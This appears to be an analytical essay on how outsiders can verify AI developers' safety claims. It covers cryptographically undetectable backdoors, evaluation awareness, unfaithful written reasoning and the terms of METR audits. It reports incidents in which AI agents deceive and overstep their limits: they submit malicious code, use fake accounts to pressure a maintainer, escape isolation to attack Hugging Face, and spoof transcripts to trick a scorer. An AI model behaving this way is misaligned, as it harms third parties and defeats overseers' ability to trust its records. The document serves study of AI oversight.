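Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that do survive inspection of the weights and the training data. These backdoors work in certain networks with one hidden layer whose weights come from a random number generator. The trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. An auditor could distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

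Suppose a coin toss decides whether an auditor gets an honest model or one with a backdoor. The backdoor is "undetectable", in the sense used here, if no efficient method lets the auditor identify which model they got noticeably more than half the time.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to some deeper networks. The first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, and the later layers can't magnify or shrink differences too much. Under these conditions, even an auditor with unlimited computing power can't reliably distinguish the models, because honest training and secret tampering produce almost the same distribution of weights. The difference between the distributions is roughly proportional to √(m/n). If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, this is 0.1, ignoring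 constant and logarithmic factors, and the best possible auditor would be right 55 percent of the time. Unlike the backdoor in the loan example, this one lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical.

None of these proofs covers a language model trained in the usual way. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, other researchers have built white-box undetectable backdoors for a class of language models, but the cryptography is far too slow for practical use, and even the versions without a backdoor must contain it.

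*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels on training examples. These are easier to deal with, because an auditor with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the hidden rule by running the same training procedure on their own copy of the model. But the auditor must already have examples of the trigger, so this doesn't help detect whether a backdoor exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it.

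An auditor could also prevent the random-number attack by supplying the random numbers, or by making the developer prove that it drew them honestly. Either would require the auditor to be involved in training rather than only inspect the finished model. These results mean that inspecting the weights can't, in general, conclusively show that a model has no backdoor if the developer might want to mislead. They don't suggest that any AI developer has planted one.

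### Which claims the weights would help settle

Most claims in a system card are about events, which the weights don't record. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) separates evidence about a model, such as its weights and training data, from evidence about its use, such as logs, system prompts and records of the tools it called. An investigator can have one without the other. For example, a business that uses another company's model may have the logs but not the weights.

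| Kind of claim | What the weights add | What else an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single observed behaviour | A way to test whether the model tends to repeat it | The transcript and system logs |
| Measured rate | An exact rerun on the right checkpoint, with or without safeguards | The original requests, settings and grading |
| Negative finding | A stronger search, which can refute the claim but not fully confirm it | Records of the developer's own search |
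| Statement about process | Very little | Training data, code, configuration files, logs and interviews |
| Comparison with a threshold | Better tests of what the model can do | A fixed rule and, for research speed, company records and interviews |
| Overall judgement of risk | Support for some steps of the argument | Evidence for all the other steps |

Access to the weights helps most with checking measured rates. An auditor with the weights could repeat Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5 as an agent without production safeguards, which the public can't do. The auditor would still need a record that identifies the checkpoint Anthropic tested, such as a digital fingerprint of the file made at the time of the test.

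The weights could also help an auditor check whether a transcript came from the model it is attributed to. The auditor would run the text through that model and measure the probability it assigns to each word. This might have caught the quotation in the Mythos Preview card that came from Opus 4.6, although two models from the same developer may assign similar probabilities.

Fine-tuning is probably the most useful addition for checking negative findings and capability thresholds. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes it in its highest access level, along with activations and gradients, partly to reduce the risk that testers underestimate a model. If a model still can't help with a dangerous task after fine-tuning, that is better evidence that it lacks the capability than a refusal or a poor answer from the commercial product.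 It isn't proof, because another tester might train the model better.

Checking statements about process depends almost entirely on records. When Anthropic misdescribed the puzzles it had used to train Opus 4.5, an auditor with the weights might have noticed that the model solved some of them suspiciously easily, but the list of training files would have shown which puzzles were used. Records can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to leading developers' source code, training data and internal test results as "currently highly limited".

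Some evidence exists only in people's memories. An auditor would have to talk to staff, preferably without a manager present, to find out why they changed their answers in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6. The auditor can also learn from interviews which records to request. But an employee can be mistaken or reluctant to contradict the company, so an interview is most useful when the auditor can compare it with a document from the time.

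## Uncertainty that the developer shares

Even the developer can't answer some questions about its model, so an auditor with access to every record and employee couldn't answer them either. For example, nobody can look up whether a model will behave as well in a year of real use as it did in a few weeks of tests. This differs from information that the developer has but readers can't see, such as which effort setting Anthropic used for Opus 5's benchmark scores.

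Many questions are hard for outside readers to settle partly because the developer withholds evidence and partly because the developer is also uncertain. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it saw far more than it could publish. It reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. Lifting the redactions would therefore remove only some of the public's uncertainty. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, but this would not resolve questions that Anthropic cannot answer itself.

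Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that the science of losing control of AI is at an early stage and has no settled way to measure whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but she thinks it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests.

### Evaluation awareness

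A behavioural test is informative only if the model would act similarly outside it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes this doubtful. A model can notice clues such as invented company names or an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave. It may mention its suspicion in its reasoning, or the suspicion may be detectable only in its activations.

Recognition does no harm if the model behaves the same either way, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. The problem is a model that behaves better because it recognises the test. Suppose a safe model always passes a set of tests. An unsafe one passes with probability:

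P(pass if unsafe) = h + (1 − h) × m

Here h is the probability that an unsafe model recognises the tests and behaves well for that reason, and m is the probability that the tests miss the problem when the model doesn't recognise them. If m is 10 percent and a reader starts out 80 percent confident that the model is safe, a pass raises that confidence to 98 percent when h is zero, 88 percent when h is 50 percent, and only 81 percent when h is 90 percent. Running more trials doesn't help if the model recognises all of them.

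The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This means that h could be large, but nobody has measured it. The 96 percent figure cannot be used as the value of h, because a model can consider that it might be in an evaluation without believing it, or believe it and act as it would have anyway.

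Anthropic reports in the Mythos 5.2 card that in 43 percent of its automated audit transcripts, internal signs connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A developer could compare transcripts with and without signs of awareness, but the comparison would be misleading if models mostly recognise the most extreme scenarios, where they might behave differently anyway.

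Concern about this problem is older than the current models. The Decoder described a study in which Needham and colleagues suggested that testers measure evaluation awareness separately, because a misaligned model that recognised a test could behave cautiously during it. METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was also about evaluation awareness, which METR thought might weaken the company's alignment assessment.

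A model may also behave worse in a test if it concludes that nothing in the test is real. In the worst case from the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 affected outsiders, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in a simulation to test whether this behaviour could be excused as a mistake about what was real.

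Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. This conclusion happened to be true in the recreated exercise but was false in the original. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less markedly. The researchers therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

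Newer models did better, but it isn't clear why. Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations on the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated, though both have far more access than the public. If it came from awareness, the improvement may disappear in real use.

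One possible remedy is to study models when they don't suspect a test. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, in favour of this. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, replied that sampling people's interactions with AI doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Real conversations are the best evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use, but they rarely include the high-stakes situations that alignment tests try to imitate.

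### The Transluce experiment

In August 2026, Transluce published an experiment on a related kind of awareness. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. They ran the models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which gives the model the logged-in user's email address. They also added a short note with the user's name and job or affiliation.

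The 280 identities formed four equal groups: prominent people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans as a baseline. The models had to predict their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate their chances of solving difficult questions, grade answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests. Each task had 100 items. Since the items didn't depend on who was asking, any consistent difference between users had to come from the identity.

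The average differences were small. With prominent AI people, the models were 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had chosen than they were with ordinary users. They rated their chance of solving a hard question 1.5 percentage points lower and gave grades 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. They reasoned before answering more often, by 4 percentage points when predicting their behaviour and by 10 on borderline requests. They refused both groups' requests about equally often.

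The effects were much larger for some individuals. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5 points, and the model was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. For the linguist Emily Bender, the model was 14 points more likely to do so. The fall in confidence for Askell was nearly eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference that large, even though some people will stand out by chance in a comparison of 280.

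The effect isn't limited to Claude. Zhong and colleagues tested 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence in their own behaviour with Askell than with ordinary users. The difference was statistically significant for 16. When they ran all 280 identities on another model, GLM-5.2, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky produced the largest overall shift, and Askell ranked 45th. An auditor therefore can't assume that a name will affect different models in the same way.

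The experiment shows that a detail unrelated to the task can change the result. A developer whose tests use only invented people may miss behaviour that depends on a real one, and staff who test the model from their work accounts may see slightly different behaviour from what customers see. The experiment doesn't show that models are more dangerous when safety researchers aren't involved. Most of the tasks measured statements and grades, not actions with consequences, and the researchers found nothing obviously harmful.

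### Why a model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Auditors could learn a lot from this text if it reliably recorded why the model acted as it did. But in the main Transluce experiment, explicit mentions of being evaluated appeared in only 1.5 percent of 14,066 trials, and explicit mentions of who the user was in 0.84 percent. The researchers could read only summaries of these models' reasoning, which may have omitted some mentions.

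The comparison of 24 models suggests that newer models mention the user's identity less often in their reasoning. The older GLM-4.6 mentioned it in 64 percent of its reasoning, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63 percent. The changes in behaviour persisted even as the mentions became rarer. Steinhardt told Krywko that researchers "don't really know how to solve it as a field".

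Training can also teach a model to leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

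Someone who looked for shortcuts only in the model's reasoning would have missed about one in nine before the penalty and more than one in three afterwards. They would also have overestimated any improvement, because the number of visible shortcuts fell faster than the total. Counting the shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention requires another method, such as checking the model's actions, but auditors have no comparably direct way to check a model's motives.

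Google cited the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers' models may have had similar training. Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's August risk report discusses a disclosure that the company had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", in his words. The reasoning can still be strong evidence, as when a model writes that it plans to cheat and then cheats. If a model writes nothing suspicious, its reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and weaker still after training that penalised suspicious text.

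### METR's October 2026 review

These problems all affect Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that argument for METR on 20 October. They read only the internal version of the August report and called their work "relatively lightweight". They had started before Anthropic announced that it would give METR closer access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

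METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The two judgements are compatible because a model with bad aims can't cause a catastrophe if it isn't capable enough. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned, and a 1 percent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.1 percent. If that second figure is 20 percent for a later model, the risk rises to 2 percent, even though the evidence about alignment hasn't changed. METR's agreement applies to the models of July 2026 and is little assurance about more capable ones.

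Anthropic could be too confident in concluding that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this conclusion with four arguments, which concern its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic presents each argument on its own as showing at most that such misalignment is "unlikely", and two as showing only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Evaluation awareness could be a shared weakness here, because it could undermine both the current tests and what Anthropic learned from testing earlier models.

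Suppose a reader is 80 percent confident that a model is aligned, then sees two pieces of evidence, each four times as likely if the model is aligned as if it is not. The first lowers the chance of misalignment from 20 percent to about 6 percent. The second lowers it further, to about 1.5 percent, if the two are independent, but may add almost nothing if both depend on the same unrecognised flaw.

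METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement is fairly weak evidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have told readers about that weakness without any advance in research.

### Whether shared ignorance excuses the developer

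A developer could object, with some justification, that critics are asking for knowledge nobody has. No existing method can prove that a model will behave well, so it is unreasonable to fault a card for failing to do so. METR read the internal report and could still offer only a best guess.

A developer that doesn't know how dangerous its model is can still state how unsure it is. It can report that the model passed its alignment tests, that the model often suspected it was being tested, and that nobody knows how much this suspicion changed its behaviour. Anthropic has done some of this. It raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low because it had become less certain, and its August report lists as a limitation the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". The lack of an estimate of how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour makes it harder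 for readers to judge whether the stated confidence is right.

Readers can check a developer's stated confidence against events only across many predictions, since a single estimate of 5 percent risk is compatible with either outcome. If a developer makes 20 independent predictions, each with 90 percent confidence, and that confidence is accurate, about two should fail, and eight or more would fail only about once in 2,400 times. Catastrophes are too rare to check this way, but a developer could predict smaller things, such as whether a wider search of its transcripts will find another serious incident. Success with such predictions wouldn't prove that its estimate of catastrophic risk was right, but repeated failure would be a good reason to distrust that estimate.

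The developer can also reduce some of this uncertainty, since it decides how long to test a model before release and which experiments to pay for. Cotra argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement, so the lack of settled methods is a reason to publish more of the evidence. But published test scenarios can end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise similar tests more easily. A developer can avoid this by withholding the scenarios and still reporting how often the model suspected it was being tested and how its behaviour changed when it did.

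## What auditors see and what readers are told

In an audit, an outside party with access the public lacks examines a developer's claims. Readers usually get the audit's conclusions but only part of its evidence. How much the audit should change their minds depends on what the auditor saw, who chose that material, and who decided how much of it the auditor could publish.

### Audits and related work

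The term "audit" is used for several kinds of outside work. In a document review, the reviewer reads the developer's argument and judges whether the evidence supports it, as Jurkovic and colleagues did with the internal version of Anthropic's August report. In commissioned testing, a developer invites an outsider to test a model, as Anthropic did when it gave METR ten days with Opus 5.5. The tester learns how the model performs, but not whether the rest of the system card is accurate.

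An embedded evaluator works inside the company. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes two examples from 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Later, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. The evaluators found new vulnerabilities at both companies. This kind of work can be very valuable even if it doesn't verify anything the company has published.

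*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal whose authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, uses the word "audit" more strictly. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs "deep, secure access to non-public information". The proposal also covers the whole company, because a model can do harm before its release and a thief can steal a model that passed every test. By this definition, a review of one document or a test of one model is at most part of an audit.

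Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts there is much to verify yet, because she thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to confirm or disprove. She would rather outside investigators produce new evidence by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them. Her objection applies better to overall judgements of risk than to statements about process, which an auditor with the right records could settle today.

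### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels measure the strength of the auditor's evidence, so a company could receive a high-level audit that finds its practices dangerous.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mostly examines a particular system | The claims about that system survived expert scrutiny, if the company's information was honest and complete | Yes, as the best of current practice |
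| AAL-2 | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company more broadly | The findings hold for more of the company's activities and depend less on its word | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | The findings are stronger again, but the company could still have deceived the auditor about something important | No |
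| AAL-4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception | The findings hold even if the company wanted to mislead | No |

Only AAL-4 would make an audit conclusive in the strict sense, and the proposal calls for research and trials to make it possible. Until then, an auditor who endorses a claim is also making an assumption about the developer's honesty, and the levels are useful because they require the auditor to state that assumption.

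Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days. METR's November verdict on automated research covered models that were almost four months old. The proposal recommends that auditors list the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change.

### The terms of five engagements

Two METR reports show how much the terms of an outside review can differ. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of catastrophic sabotage. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents used inside four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

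METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and Brinsa describe the access METR had for the autumn assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The table lists these four alongside the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues.

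| Engagement | Scope | Evidence the evaluators had | Time | Company's power over publication | What METR could tell readers about limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, an internal review of it, sample test data, written answers, calls with staff and one structured interview | About ten weeks | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication and changed nothing | Its opinion of the redactions, without their content |
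| Four-company pilot, 2026 | Agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's most capable internal models, with their full written reasoning, and other non-public information | Four-week assessment window | Companies approved which non-public facts METR could use and could leave silently, but had no right to approve the report | Any redactions it judged highly relevant |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Seven questions about the attack | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, answers from staff, and API access for experiments | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms | The scope, the terms and whether important redactions remained undescribed |
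| Misalignment review, October 2026 | One section of Anthropic's August report | The internal version of the report | "Relatively lightweight" | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither | That Anthropic had these powers and had not used them |
| Acceleration assessment, autumn 2026 | Whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Internal scores, training and staffing data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews | Eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | That it had redacted material, and whether findings depended on it |

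Longer assessments don't always give auditors more direct access to the models. In the autumn assessment, METR had eleven weeks and saw scores for unreleased models, but it didn't request or receive access to the models themselves. In the four-company pilot, it could run the companies' best internal models.

### What the evaluators took on trust

Early in the 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that it wanted the company to confirm. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability. Another was that there was no known reason for the model's written reasoning to look misleadingly innocent. METR asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers, since they might notice a false one. METR has published the questions but could not publish the answers.

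METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the checklist, though one interview is a weak check. If a fifth of the relevant staff knew of a problem, there would be an 80 percent chance that one randomly chosen employee was unaware of it, and about an 11 percent chance that ten were all unaware. Volunteers may also differ from their colleagues.

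METR learned more from its written questions. In the checklist, Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction depended on Anthropic searching its own records and reporting the result.

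METR could not directly verify some other answers, including Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, which it was shown. These estimates combine the amount of computation used in training with improvements in method, and they were part of the case that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models. When METR announced the review, it acknowledged that it had relied on Anthropic's good faith for many claims and that its practices would not hold up if a developer tried to game the process.

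This is a serious limit, but the review still has some value. Questions and follow-ups work well when a developer is honest but careless, as the corrected answer about training pressure shows. A developer that wanted to mislead could have repeated its first answer and supplied a few records that agreed with it.

Anthropic also changed its report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Some of the issues in the final version are new, so Anthropic resolved more than the difference between the two counts. Readers got a better report, but they can't tell from METR's final verdict how good Anthropic's argument was before METR helped improve it.

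The Hugging Face investigation ran into a different problem, because the agents had tried to falsify the records. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated while they attempted ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and tried to trick the scoring program. They wrongly assumed that it would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had managed to make the transcript show, in places, a different command from the one it ran.

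All the observed spoofing was small in scale, so it probably doesn't affect the main findings. But it weakens an assumption behind most audits, that authentic logs show what happened, because an honest company can hand over a complete, unedited transcript that is still partly false.

The three investigators couldn't read everything either, because each of the 1,300 or so transcripts was extremely long. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the agents' activity was also missing from the data.

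OpenAI had planned for two days on site. It invited the team back after they questioned how it had put the datasets together, and again after they reported that the data were incomplete. If the investigation had ended on schedule, its conclusions would have rested on a poorer sample. OpenAI deserves credit for both invitations, but auditors need a right to return, because they often can't tell what else to ask for until they have seen the first batch of evidence.

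OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded several things readers might expect it to cover, including earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also wrote its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and were not asked to confirm. Their findings therefore corroborate OpenAI's account only where the two overlap.

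According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation of such an incident would require researchers to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Searching the training data would help to show whether the attack was a one-off or the result of a habit learned in training, a question that the agreed scope largely excluded. Some readers of the report complained that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. METR, however, praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders while the company's own investigation was still under way, and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

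### Control over the published report

In the four-company pilot, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts METR could use in the public report. Before approving any of its information for the public report, a company could leave without METR telling anyone. Readers know that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed, but not whether another company started and left.

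When companies leave silently, an industry can look safer than it is. Suppose 30 of 100 companies would receive alarming findings, and half of those 30 would leave. The published reports would cover 85 companies, of which 15, or about 18 percent, had alarming findings. A reader who took these reports as representative would miss that the true rate was 30 percent. If METR had disclosed the number of departures without naming the companies, readers could have allowed for this.

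The option to leave probably also helped METR recruit companies for a voluntary exercise. The result was unflattering for those that stayed, as METR concluded that their internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, although the agents could not have made these deployments highly robust.

The companies received a courtesy draft a week before publication. METR made minor edits in response to their comments but did not need their approval, and it considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. It acknowledged that it objected to redactions only when they mattered a lot, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". It explained these compromises by saying that its work depends on good relations with companies, and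 it made a similar admission about the Hugging Face report.

METR now puts a redaction summary at the top of its reports. In the one for the four-company pilot, METR states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is much better than saying nothing about redactions, because it rules out the possibility that METR knew of a redacted fact that would overturn its conclusions. But METR decides what counts as important. It acknowledges that companies removed several interesting details supporting its main claims, and that these removals did not affect the summary. A reader with a different question, such as which company monitors its agents best, might have found those details crucial.

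Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the autumn assessment, but METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

The published part of that evidence leaves a wide range of possibilities open. METR's main benchmark estimate is 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but according to Lorica, the estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though Brinsa reports that neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised the team.

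METR relied partly on evidence the public can't see when it settled on "about twice" and when it tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can argue about the benchmark analysis, but they can't tell whether METR gave the hidden evidence too much weight. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Staff conversations and formal attestation

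Auditors learn a lot from talking to staff, but what they learn is hard to publish. An employee may be guessing or repeating a rumour, or may be the only person who could have known a fact, which would make them easy for managers to identify.

In November 2026, OpenAI reached agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and Goodfire (which develops interpretability tools). Before Apollo publishes a finding that comes from talking to staff, it needs either independent support or a formal attestation, which is a company's signed statement that a fact is true.

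Suppose an engineer tells an auditor that the company's monitoring covers every internal agent. Under this rule, the auditor could look for logs that show the coverage or ask the company to sign a statement confirming it. Signing makes the company responsible for the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the company can't dismiss it as one employee's misunderstanding, so it has a reason to check before signing.

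An attestation still shows only what the company is prepared to assert. Anthropic's first answer about training pressure in 2025 was apparently sincere, and the company might have signed the same answer if METR had not asked for details. An attestation is therefore most useful when it is specific and public, and when someone can later check it against the records. METR's checklist resembled an attestation in some ways, but Anthropic's answers stayed private, so the public could not hold the company to them.

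The rule can also skew what readers see toward reassuring facts, even when nobody lies, because a company will gladly sign a reassuring statement but may refuse to sign an embarrassing one. Suppose staff tell an auditor ten reassuring facts and ten worrying ones, all true. The company attests to all ten reassuring facts but only two of the worrying ones, and the auditor finds documents that support another four of the worrying ones. Readers will then see ten reassuring facts and six worrying ones.

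Dropping the rule would be worse in some cases, since an auditor could then publish a rumour as a finding. The auditor could instead report how many findings it left out for lack of support, and how many of those would have made its conclusion less favourable. Even these counts could expose a source at a small company or in a small team, so the auditor might have to give only rough ranges.

### Moving trust from the developer to the auditor

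Without an audit, a reader has to trust the developer's account of its evidence. If an auditor examines that evidence but publishes only a verdict, the reader has to trust the auditor instead, because the verdict is the only thing the reader has seen that would look different if the developer's claim were false.

How much the verdict is worth depends on how likely the auditor is to be competent and candid. Suppose a good auditor endorses a true claim 95 percent of the time and a false one 5 percent of the time, while a poor auditor endorses 95 percent of claims whether they are true or false. If r is the probability that the auditor is good, then:

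P(endorsement if the claim is false) = r × 0.05 + (1 − r) × 0.95

A reader who is 50 percent confident in a claim and certain that the auditor is good should become 95 percent confident after the auditor endorses it. The figure falls to 87 percent if the reader is 90 percent sure that the auditor is good, and to 66 percent if the reader is 50 percent sure. More work by the auditor does not remove this limit, because the reader's doubt is about the auditor.

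At current levels of assurance, an audit shifts only part of the reader's trust from the developer to the auditor, because the developer usually supplies the evidence. Suppose r is 0.9, but when the claim is false there is a 10 percent chance that the developer has selected its records so well that even a good auditor is as likely to endorse the claim as if it were true. The reader's confidence after an endorsement then falls from 87 to about 81 percent.

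This transfer can still be worthwhile. An auditor doesn't lose a product launch if its findings are unfavourable, though its funding and social ties may give it other reasons to be lenient. It also builds a record across many companies, and if that record includes published disagreements, readers have some reason to believe the auditor when it agrees with a company. METR, for example, has publicly criticised both of Anthropic's 2026 arguments about automated research.

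A second auditor also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If r is 0.9 for each and there is no deception by the developer, endorsements from both would raise a reader's confidence from 50 to about 98 percent. But if both auditors work from the same selected records, the second may add very little. Anthropic has also engaged the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Readers will benefit most if the evaluators can request different evidence and publish their disagreements.

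Cotra proposes that auditors publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying about what it saw, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. Publishing the evidence would also make it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. If an evaluator hired by a company reports only a general verdict, nobody outside can tell whether the investigation was any good.

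To continue the example, suppose that experts who read the published evidence expose 80 percent of mistaken endorsements and never reject a correct one. With r at 0.9 and an honest developer, an endorsement that survives their scrutiny should raise a reader's confidence from 50 to about 97 percent, compared with 87 percent for an endorsement published without evidence. This gain depends on experts reading the evidence, and they will miss anything that the auditor left out or the developer never handed over.

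Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, thinks a careful reader of their report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. The report has a detailed account of the methods, long quotations from the agents and estimates of the main quantities. But the team did not publish its code or the prompts it used to analyse the transcripts. The private report also contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed the team to publish only 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Readers can assess most of the argument, but they have to trust the investigators' choice of examples and the accuracy of their paraphrases.

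### Anthropic's reasons for redaction and the replies

Anthropic says it withholds some of its safety evidence because of misuse risks and commercial sensitivity. Its alternative to full publication is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, defended the redactions in the autumn assessment in a 4 December letter to a parliamentary committee that had asked for the unredacted report. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the omitted information even with the committee. Like McCandlish, she accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

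The case for redaction is strongest for details that rivals could copy, such as a faster training method, because Anthropic can publish more later but can't easily undo a disclosure.

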